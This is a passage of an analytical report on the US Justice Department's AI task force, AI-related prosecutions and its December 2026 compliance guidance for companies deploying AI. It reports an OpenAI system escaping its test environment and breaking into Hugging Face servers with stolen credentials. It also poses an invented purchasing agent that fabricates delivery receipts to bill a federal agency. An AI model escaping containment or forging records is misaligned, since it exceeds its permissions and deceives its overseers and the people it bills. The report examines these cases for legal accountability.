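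The quotations are anonymous, and the second is explicitly an impression. A colleague who lost an argument with Woodward might describe him this way. A senior official can also intervene if the attorney general allows it. The objection in the article's title is serious, because a company cannot go to prison and a fine may harm shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. Someone could object on these grounds and still want to prosecute the executives responsible.

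Even so, the account matters for the task force because Weiss's plan for better reporting and stronger controls works only if companies think neglecting them could have serious consequences. If they believe one of the leaders will intervene on their behalf, they will take that threat much less seriously, whatever the other leader says. AI companies with good lawyers would have an incentive to take their cases straight to Woodward.

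The department's public statements since then have been mixed. In December, Blanche promised to continue "investigating and prosecuting SI misconduct". In the same release, Woodward stressed that the department wants companies "big and small" to adopt the technology, and spoke of making sure that Americans "are not inadvertently victimized". "Inadvertently" suggests an accident that a careful company can avoid. That fairly describes many AI failures, but it doesn't sound like a warning to companies that break the law on purpose.

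### First reactions

Much of the early commentary was about the name. Novak (2026), in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, called the release "kind of jarring to read" and treated it as a leftover of Trump's effort to rebrand AI. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, published by Engadget on November 6, was drier. Bonk summed up the group's job with Blanche's phrase about technology not being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", but "something called" in the title suggests skepticism about the label.

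Begeek's *Aux États-Unis, le vocabulaire de l'IA devient une affaire politique* (2026), a French report, described the choice of words as a clear political signal. It also said the initiative had a credibility problem because of accusations against Blanche and pressure on the large technology companies. That criticism is more substantial than mockery of the name, because a task force that may have to decide whether to charge a politically connected company needs people to believe it decides on the evidence.

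Novak's other argument concerned timing. Democrats had won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 252 of the 435 House seats, with some races still undecided. Novak expected the new majorities to begin investigations in January and thought technology executives would humor Trump less as his power declined. Novak may be right, but a month later the six signatories of the accord were still setting dates for their audits with the White House. The criticism also does not weaken the practical case for the task force, because the lack of coordination would have been a problem under any name.

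The election affected the department itself more quickly. A senior legal adviser to Blanche announced their departure on the Friday after the vote, one of several prominent resignations that week, according to Law360's *Top Blanche Adviser Among Latest To Exit DOJ*. There is no sign that the resignations were connected to the task force, but they were bad news for it, because a new internal group depends on senior people staying long enough to make other offices cooperate.

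Favorable comment from outside the government was mostly about the White House Force. In early December, Frances Townsend argued in a RealClearDefense article that the Force had a chance to strengthen national security. RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) featured the article. The strongest praise for the Justice Department's task force came from Blanche, Woodward and Weiss, who had launched it.

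### What the announcement leaves out

The department gave more detail when it set up its previous AI group. The comparison below uses the January memorandum for that group and, for the new task force, the November announcement and Dille's description of its mandate.

| | AI Litigation Task Force | Super Intelligence Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Memorandum from the attorney general | News release; unclear whether a memorandum exists |
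| Purpose | Challenging state AI laws in court | Coordinating AI enforcement and linking the department to the Force |
| Leaders | Attorney general or a designee, with the associate attorney general as vice chair | Woodward and Weiss |
| Member offices | Four offices, with room for more | None in J News Network's account |
| White House contacts | Four advisers, on which state laws to challenge | The chair of the Force, with no list of subjects |

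J News Network's account also includes no staff numbers, budget or duty to report. The missing budget is the least surprising, since an internal task force doesn't normally get one from its founding document. But without staff numbers, the announcement could describe either a few officials who meet once a month or a team that works on AI cases every day.

The task force would be easier to judge if it had to report on its work. Woodward and Weiss have no public deadline to report like the one Sessions set for the Cyber-Digital Task Force in 2018. Outsiders can count the AI cases the department announces, but the department would have brought many of those without the task force, and an increase might only reflect wider use of AI. Outsiders might also never see the task force's best work, such as persuading two offices not to bring conflicting cases. Congress could ask the task force to account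 for its work, and the majorities that take over in January have more reason to ask than the outgoing ones did.

The biggest practical gap is that the task force's authority inside the department is unclear. Suppose a US attorney in Texas is about to charge a company whose AI system cheated a federal health program, while civil lawyers in Washington are negotiating a settlement with the same company. To "coordinate" them might mean telling each about the other, asking one to wait, or deciding which case goes first. The announcement doesn't say whether the US attorney must notify the task force, or who decides if the two sides disagree. Woodward probably has the rank to settle it if Blanche backed him, but he would be acting as associate attorney general, and it is hard to tell what the task force would have added.

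## Unlawful misuse of American AI technology: the laws and the cases

Congress passed most of the laws that the task force can use long before chatbots were widely available. Which law applies depends on the kind of misuse. Some people take the technology itself by stealing designs, smuggling chips, or training a rival model on an American model's answers. Others use AI to commit ordinary crimes such as fraud or hacking. The victim of a theft is usually the company that owned the technology, while the government treats smuggling as a threat to national security. The victims of a scam may never have heard of the company whose model the scammer used.

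The three groups the department named in November (foreign states, international criminal organizations, and individuals or companies that break the law) can do either, but nearly all of the best-known cases so far involve taking the technology.

### The main statutes

| Law | What the government must prove | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | The person knowingly stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
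| Trade secret theft | The person knowingly stole a trade secret for the benefit of someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this would injure the owner | 10 years and a fine |
| Export control violations | The person willfully exported a controlled item without the required license, or conspired to | 20 years and a $1 million fine per violation |
| Computer fraud | The person intentionally got into a computer without authorization and took information, or intentionally damaged a computer | 1 to 10 years for most first offenses; life if intentional damage causes a death |
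| Wire fraud | The person used phone lines or the internet in a scheme to get money or property through a lie that mattered | 20 years; 30 if the scheme affects a bank |
| False Claims Act (civil) | A person or company knowingly made a false claim for government money, and the falsehood mattered to payment | No prison; three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim |

The first two laws protect only trade secrets. The information must have economic value because others don't know it, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company's unpublished chip design would normally qualify, unlike its published research paper. The same theft can violate both laws, but only one requires prosecutors to show a link to a foreign government, which is often the hardest thing to prove.

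Export control law differs in that the technology need not be secret or stolen. Willfully sending chips to a restricted destination without a license from the Commerce Department is a crime, even if the smuggler paid full price for them. "Willfully" means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Commerce can impose civil penalties without proving this, so an exporter who made an honest mistake may still be fined.

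In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly. It held that people who are entitled to see information don't violate the act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The defendant was a police officer who had looked up a license plate for money.

Under the False Claims Act, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. If a hospital's AI billing tool inflates diagnoses and managers ignore repeated warnings, the government may be able to recover three times what it overpaid without proving that anyone meant to cheat. Whistleblowers can bring these suits on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

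### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology and uploaded them to his personal Google cloud account, according to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

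While at Google, he secretly worked with two technology companies in China. He negotiated to become chief technology officer of the first, a startup that had offered him about $14,800 a month, according to the 2024 indictment. He founded the second and was its chief executive. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

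The FBI arrested him in March 2024. Prosecutors eventually charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of both crimes. To show that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, prosecutors pointed to presentations in which he cited China's national policy on AI. They also pointed to his application to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai city government, in which he wrote that he planned to help China reach an internationally competitive level of computing power.

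On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). He let the trade secret verdict stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

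The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it is a warning to prosecutors. An engineer who takes secrets to China and tells investors that the government favors the industry may only be trying to get rich. Almost any AI startup in China could claim to serve a national goal, and if such claims were enough, there would be almost no difference between the two crimes. The government can appeal such an acquittal because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. It is unclear whether the government has appealed.

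Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Each carries up to 10 years in prison.

On October 19 the State Department also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The act, which became law in January 2023, requires sanctions on certain foreigners who commit or profit from significant trade secret theft. One of the five was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded in 2023. The others were MiraclePlus, an investment firm that runs programs for startups, and three entities connected to it. Americans may not invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their stock or debt. Beijing objected strongly, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

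The State Department did not need a jury, or proof that Ding meant to help a government, to impose sanctions. Sanctions are therefore easier to secure than an espionage conviction, though they cannot put anyone in prison.

### Yih-Shyan Liaw and the diverted servers

The largest smuggling case began with an indictment, unsealed on March 19, 2026, that charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, and was a senior vice president and board member. Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

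The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes the alleged scheme in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, identified in the indictment only as "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False records made Company-1 look like the final user.

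Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, but they don't say that all the servers Company-1 bought reached China. Nobody in the scheme had an export license.

Super Micro checked where its servers were. To fool its compliance team, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas while the real machines were in China. Some of the replicas later reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for that inspection by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas.

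If the allegations are true, they show that audits can fail to stop smuggling. Inspectors who count boxes and read serial numbers can be looking at the wrong boxes, especially when a member of the manufacturer's board is helping to arrange the boxes.

The indictment charges each man with three conspiracies. Conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. Conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country and conspiring to defraud the United States carry up to five years each. A judge would decide any sentence.

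Under a deal with prosecutors, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, lists them as the three conspiracies and obstruction of justice. His sentencing is set for September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. That would leave time for him to testify against Liaw first, but it is not known whether his deal requires him to.

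Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Super Micro's board. Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defense. The company is not a defendant. It said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators.

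On December 8 the department unsealed a new version of the indictment that added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. It accuses him of using his own companies as a front to place orders for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and for customers in China. Some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly also financed server purchases for Megaspeed, as reported in Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). He faces the same three conspiracy charges, with a combined maximum sentence of 30 years. It is unclear whether Megaspeed is the "Company-1" from March.

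| Defendant | Role alleged | Status on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Super Micro co-founder who steered the orders | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty; awaiting sentence |
| Shuwei Shao | Financed and fronted orders for Megaspeed | Fugitive |

In a similar case in early October, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China, Constantin reported.

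### The Senate hearing on smuggled chips

The servers in the Liaw case contained Nvidia chips, and senators wanted to know how much the company knew about where its chips ended up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Two days earlier, House lawmakers had questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.

Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang told the senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first acknowledgment that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. It was at least his first in public, but Gioino (2026) had reported the day before, in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, that Huang admitted in the House session that some chips had ended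 up in China.

Huang believed the smuggling happened after Nvidia sold its chips to computer manufacturers, who build them into servers for data centers and cloud companies. He also believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Senator Andy Kim pressed him about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers linked to China's military. Huang answered that such users were hard to identify because "they're not my customers".

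This defense matters legally because a prosecutor who wanted to charge Nvidia with an export crime would have to show that it acted willfully, and a seller deceived by a buyer has not done so. But courts can treat a company's deliberate blindness to a likely crime as knowledge. The warnings Nvidia received and its response to them are therefore important, which is why a Republican senator is demanding letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the government had told the company. The committee has also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

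Megaspeed also came up at the hearing. Jensen Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of connections to Chinese intelligence. He said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about only from recent news reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren thought the relationship was a distraction. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), her main questions were how he had spent years putting national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that".

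The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in data centers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Border inspections cannot solve this problem because the chips never enter China. It is also much harder to determine whether the developer or the data center has broken an export rule than it is when someone ships servers to China.

As remedies, Huang cited the new compliance and national security positions Nvidia has created and Fleet Intelligence, a technology it has developed to help verify a chip's identity and location. He conceded that not every customer or country would accept the technology.

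On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The official was not under oath, and Mollman and Feldman do not name the official. The statement was unusual because the department ordinarily avoids commenting on whom it is or isn't investigating. It came five days before the charges against Shao, while the department's smuggling investigation was still running.

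"No evidence" is weaker than "cleared", since prosecutors can find new evidence, and Congress was still asking for records. Even so, the new indictment does not charge Huang or Nvidia. Legal experts thought Huang would probably avoid indictment but could lose his security clearance (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony raises questions about possible legal fallout*).

### Distillation

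A company can ask an American AI model millions of questions, record the answers, and train its own model to answer the same way. This technique, called distillation, may let the company obtain American AI technology without stealing files or smuggling chips. Developers routinely distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

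In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American AI models on a large scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), dates the practice to at least late 2024. The companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and greatly reduces their development time and costs.

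The alleged methods matter for the law. According to the agencies, the companies:

- bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers
- went through resellers that automatically obscure who is asking
- used a gray market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", to get around geographic restrictions
- switched automatically to another route when an American company tried to block them
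- drew out the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their final answers

The agencies call the activity malicious, but the legal wrong they name in their summary is a breach of the American companies' terms of use, which is ordinarily a matter for a civil suit between companies. The FBI is part of the Justice Department, so its signature shows that the department takes the problem seriously, but the advisory recommends defenses and does not charge anyone with a crime. No known prosecution has tested whether this kind of distillation is a crime, and the answer depends on the statute.

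**Wire fraud** looks like the best fit. Someone who lies about who or where they are to get an account has made a false statement over the internet, and the lie matters if the company would otherwise have refused. The distiller could argue that it paid the normal price, so the American company lost nothing. The Supreme Court weakened that defense in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which held that fraud does not require intent to cause the victim financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that the distiller lied and that it obtained money or property. A customer who gave a true name and then broke the terms may not have lied, and it is uncertain whether a chatbot's answers count as property.

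**The computer fraud law** fits less well but could still apply. A paying customer is authorized to use the model, and after *Van Buren* it is doubtful that using the answers for a forbidden purpose makes the access criminal. A prosecutor has a stronger case against a customer who gets back in after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that a company that kept using Facebook's computers after being told to stop had accessed them without authorization. For a prosecutor relying on this law, the automatic switching between routes is therefore probably the most useful part of the agencies' account.

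**Trade secret law** is hard to apply to distillation, because a company can hardly call its model's answers secret when it sells them to anyone with a subscription. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are secret, but the distiller never sees them. The distiller uses the answers to imitate the model, and federal law does not count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, at least in civil suits.

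But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), another appeals court held that using a bot to collect a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A model's hidden reasoning may be easier to protect than its answers, because some developers deliberately keep it from users. Economic espionage would be even harder to prove. The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but that wouldn't prove that a company intended to benefit the government, and Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding despite stronger evidence.

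**Export controls** probably do not apply. They cover controlled goods, software and technical information, and most answers from a public chatbot are none of these. An answer containing restricted weapons data would be an exception.

Even a sound legal theory would be hard to enforce because the companies and most of their staff are in China. Chang and Shao are already beyond the reach of American courts, even though their case includes surveillance video. Miley (2026), in *The US Confronts China's Industrial-Scale AI Theft*, asked whether anything could be done. Sanctions like those in the Ding case are one possibility, but the law behind them also requires the theft of a trade secret. Congress could instead pass a statute that forbids this kind of distillation, but it would have to avoid banning ordinary distillation.

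### Crimes committed with AI

Prosecutors rarely need to prove that a defendant used AI. In September 2024, for example, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. Each charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. They alleged that he used AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs, had automated accounts play them billions of times on streaming services, and collected more than $10 million in royalties.

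Smith allegedly lied that real people were listening to his AI-generated songs, and the scheme would have been just as illegal if he had written them by hand. AI mattered because it supplied so many songs. A billion plays spread over a huge catalog were much harder to notice than the same number on a few tracks.

Similarly, a person who uses an AI model to hack into a power company's network commits the same offense as one who types every command. Intent is harder to prove when an AI system breaks in without anyone having planned it, which is a problem for the companies covered by the December guidance.

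The law generally treats a crime the same whether or not AI was used, but there are exceptions. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. In 2024, under President Biden, the department also said its prosecutors would seek longer sentences where AI had made a crime more dangerous, but it is unclear whether that policy is still in effect.

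Blanche said in December that SI can "introduce new ways in which criminal conduct can occur", according to the Department of Justice. So far, no known case over such conduct carries the task force's name. The closest since November 5 is the new indictment in the server case, which the department said involved "Super Intelligence Technology". In March, it had called the same kind of hardware "artificial intelligence technology". But the task force was only about a month old, and Blanche said investigators had been working on the case for more than a year. He credited the Commerce Department and the FBI.

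## December 2026: the guidance for companies that build or use AI

When prosecutors suspect a company of a crime, they look at how hard it tried to prevent one. On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a nine-page memorandum telling them how to assess this at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. He sent it to all US attorneys and the heads of all the department's divisions, offices and agencies. He issued it in coordination with the Super Intelligence Task Force, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026).

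It is unclear how much of the text the task force wrote. The department's news release names the task force in its title, but the instructions come from Blanche. The task force may revise them as the technology and the cases change, so its leaders can continue to influence how prosecutors judge these companies.

The guidance covers far more than AI developers. It uses the same broad definition as the renaming order, so it applies to a hospital with an automated billing system as much as to OpenAI.

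### Why prosecutors assess compliance programs

Since the Supreme Court's 1909 decision in *New York Central v. United States*, American courts have been able to convict a company of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company can be guilty even if it told the employee not to do it. A good compliance program is therefore not in itself a defense at trial.

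A company's compliance program matters as early as when prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. They can drop the case, agree not to prosecute if the company pays and reforms, file a charge and dismiss it after a few years of good behavior, or insist on a guilty plea. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), the standard handbook on the subject, tells prosecutors to consider how good the program was at the time of the offense and how good it is when they decide on charges, so a company can still help itself by fixing its program after the crime.

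The assessment also affects settlement terms, including the size of the fine and whether the company must accept an outside monitor. The department's Corporate Enforcement Section will check that companies keep to their criminal settlements, according to Appel (2026) in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*.

### When unplanned AI behavior is a crime

"Using SI does not change the elements of an offense," Blanche wrote. The elements are what prosecutors must prove, usually a forbidden act and a state of mind. The law does not recognize a state of mind in software, so prosecutors must prove that a person had the required one. Under the guidance, unexpected behavior by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability. But people who take part in a crime with the required state of mind can still be liable if they gave the task to an AI system.

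Willful participation is the simpler case. For example, a sales director who tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to inflate invoices has committed ordinary fraud.

Willful blindness is harder to prove. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that a person believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who suspects an agent of forging receipts and switches off its log would meet that test, but one who never thought about the agent would not, however careless that was. Blanche also noted that willful blindness is enough only for offenses whose definitions allow it.

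Bad controls are not a crime in themselves, with a few exceptions. Robinson reports that, under most statutes, prosecutors may judge a company's controls deficient without "necessarily establishing mental state". One exception is the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to have a program against money laundering.

Lawyers had been arguing about this since the summer, when an OpenAI system escaped from its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports several lawyers' views on whether companies could be guilty of hacking in such cases. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to call the intrusions intentional. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, thought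 the department did have statutes that could apply to a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked.

The guidance is closer to Raj's view. The tiger is a good analogy for a civil suit, where the owner of a wild animal generally pays for the harm it does. Criminal law usually requires more. The main computer fraud statute punishes reckless damage only by someone who intentionally accessed the computer, and no one at OpenAI is known to have intended that access.

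A second incident could be harder to excuse. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicted that attacks by AI agents would come to count as foreseeable risks, and that companies using advanced agents would need reasonable protections. An executive who has read reports of several escapes and reruns the same test with the same faulty barrier can hardly claim to be surprised by the next one. But knowing that a model might escape is different from believing that it very probably will, so foreseeability would help a civil plaintiff more than it would help a prosecutor.

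### What a company should be able to show

Prosecutors start with the questions they ask about any compliance program: is it well designed, does it have enough resources and authority, and does it work in practice? For AI, the answers depend mostly on four things.

According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), companies should be able to explain what they have authorized their AI to do. Prosecutors will also ask who was responsible for overseeing the work and whether the controls were a reasonable response to its risks. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" are not enough to make a compliance program effective. For example, an agent with a spending limit of $5,000 per order could place 50 orders of $4,900 without exceeding its permissions.

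Companies should be ready to describe the tools they use to track and reduce risks. Weiss, the task force's co-chair, spoke of monitoring "impact", which takes more than counting what the AI did. A dashboard may show that an agent sent 300 invoices with no errors reported, but the company also needs to know whether the goods arrived.

**Independent testing.** Weiss also urged companies to welcome independent testing. The guidance doesn't specify a method, so a small business might ask an employee from another department to try to trick its agent, while a frontier developer would need outside specialists. In both cases, someone who did not build the system should also assess it.

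Prosecutors will consider how management learns of AI incidents and responds to them, and whether a company's leaders seem to understand the risks of its AI and have put suitable controls in place. A policy that sends every alert to an unmonitored mailbox would count against the company.

Blanche told prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions and warnings, and of what the AI system did. Robinson lists two of the sample questions: whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside firms, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began.

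The most contentious example is zero data retention, under which the AI provider stores neither a customer's prompts nor the model's answers. Prosecutors are to ask whether this choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence.

Companies have good reasons to keep fewer records. A law firm or a hospital may choose zero retention to protect its clients or patients, and Robinson thinks it is still unclear how prosecutors will treat choices made to comply with privacy laws. Stored prompts can also hurt a company in court. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which one side had to hand over all the prompts and outputs its investigators and witnesses had used, including the failed attempts. A company can reduce the conflict by logging an agent's actions (orders, payments, emails) and discarding most of the conversation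 around them. That would probably satisfy a prosecutor in a billing case, but perhaps not in a case that depended on what an employee had told the agent to do.

### Credit for finding and reporting problems

Blanche told prosecutors not to assume that a compliance program failed just because a crime occurred. They may credit a program that gave AI suitable attention and resources even if it did not prevent the misconduct. He wrote that detection that leads to prompt repair and self-reporting "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively".

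The department already rewarded companies for reporting their own wrongdoing. In March 2026 it adopted its first corporate enforcement policy for all its criminal cases except antitrust, according to The Washington Times (2026). The outcome depends on whether the company disclosed the wrongdoing voluntarily, cooperated and fixed the problem. Benesch's *Compliance and Self-Disclosure of Misconduct Must be Top Priorities for Corporate Organizations* (2025) explained that under an earlier policy, a company that met all its conditions would not face charges. A company whose disclosure narrowly missed them would in most cases get a three-year agreement not to prosecute.

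A company that waits may lose the chance. In October, the fraud division announced a whistleblower program to encourage tips about business fraud, Appel reported. Months earlier, the Orange County Bar Association's *The Big Squeeze* (2026) had warned businesses that if they didn't investigate and fix their problems quickly, "someone else might beat you to the punch".

The White House Force told AI developers in October to report incidents, as Stan described. It is unclear whether prosecutors would treat a report to the Force as a voluntary disclosure to the Justice Department.

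### A hypothetical case: the purchasing agent

In an invented case, a company repairs vehicles for a federal agency, which reimburses it for parts. The company's AI purchasing agent orders the parts and invoices the agency. The agent's instructions stress quick reimbursement. When a supplier runs out of stock, the agent, without being told to, bills the agency anyway and makes up a delivery receipt.

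*With a weak program*, the agent sends invoices without anyone's approval. Its only legal safeguard is a line in its instructions about following the law. The company uses zero data retention and keeps no logs of its own. In the third month, a warehouse clerk emails the operations manager to say that the agency is paying for brakes that never arrived. The manager suspects that the agent is inventing receipts and tells the clerk to stop comparing invoices with deliveries. False billing reaches $2 million before the clerk reports it to the government.

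Prosecutors would probably find no crime in the first two months, because no person knew or suspected anything. After the email, however, the manager believed the invoices were very probably false and blocked the check that would have confirmed it, which is willful blindness. Because the manager was doing the company's work and the company got the money, prosecutors could charge both the manager and the company with fraud.

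The company would then do badly on every point of the compliance review, from the agent's unlimited authority to the missing records. The victim is also a federal program. Under an October memorandum, that is one of the factors on which prosecutors "must place great weight" in corporate fraud cases, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. The company could expect to plead guilty or, at best, to receive a deferred charge with a fine and years of supervision. It would also face a civil claim under the False Claims Act.

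*With a strong program*, the agent only drafts invoices, and the billing system releases them once a warehouse scan confirms delivery. An outside tester has tried the agent on orders that could not be filled. A software update disables the delivery check, and 11 false invoices totaling $40,000 go out. A daily comparison of bills and deliveries catches them. The manager stops the agent that afternoon, saves the logs and tells the general counsel, who informs the board. The company repays the agency and reports itself to the department.

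No one in this version had a guilty state of mind, which the company can prove with its logs, so there is no crime to charge. But if one employee had noticed the false invoices and kept sending them to meet the company's sales target, the company could be guilty under the 1909 rule. Prosecutors would then have to decide whether to use that rule, and the guidance gives them good grounds not to use it against a company that found the problem, stopped it and came forward.

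The hardest version is the weak program without the clerk's email. The agency loses the same $2 million, but nobody at the company suspected anything, and weak controls alone do not prove intent. The company would probably avoid criminal charges, though a civil court might find it reckless. Its criminal exposure depends more on the email than on the controls, which gives a cynical company a reason not to look hard for problems. The credit for detection and the threat of whistleblowers reduce that incentive but do not remove it.

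### The 2024 guidance

Much of this guidance comes from the Biden administration. In March 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced that the department would consider how well a company managed the risks of AI whenever it assessed a compliance program, Carrier Management (2024) reported. The Criminal Division consulted corporate compliance executives on the details, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. On September 23, 2024, the division published the fifth version of its handbook, with new questions about AI.

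According to The Texas Lawbook, prosecutors were to ask, among other things, whether people sufficiently oversaw the AI, especially in high-risk uses, and whether the company measured its performance against a "baseline of human decision-making". They were also to ask how the company guarded against misuse by insiders, for example through monitoring, alerts, continuous testing and human review. Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Criminal Division, gave false approvals and documents generated by AI as examples of the schemes that concerned her, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024). The purchasing agent's receipts would fit that description.

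The December guidance supplements the handbook. Even its promise of credit for a program that fails adapts earlier policy. Global Relay's *The DOJ revises Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs to spotlight new tech* noted that in 2024, prosecutors could credit a program that gave "appropriate attention and resources to high-risk transactions" even if it failed to prevent an infraction. Blanche applied nearly the same words to SI.

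| | September 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Criminal Division | Attorney general, with the task force |
| Form | AI questions within a general handbook | Separate memorandum on AI for the whole department |
| Main concern | How a company assesses and manages the risks of AI | What a company lets AI do, and whether it can reconstruct what happened |
| Human role | Sufficient oversight, measured against human decisions | Named responsibility for work handed to AI |
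| Liability for unplanned behavior | Not covered by the AI questions | No criminal liability from the behavior alone |

The biggest change is the attention to AI agents. In 2024 a typical worry was an employee using AI to forge a document, but by 2026 prosecutors also have to consider software that forges one by itself.

### The accord as a yardstick

Blanche also drew on the voluntary White House accord, which the memorandum calls "informative", Robinson reports. Smalley says the memorandum cites the accord's call for rigorous internal controls that keep the technology working as planned and for problems to be found and fixed quickly.

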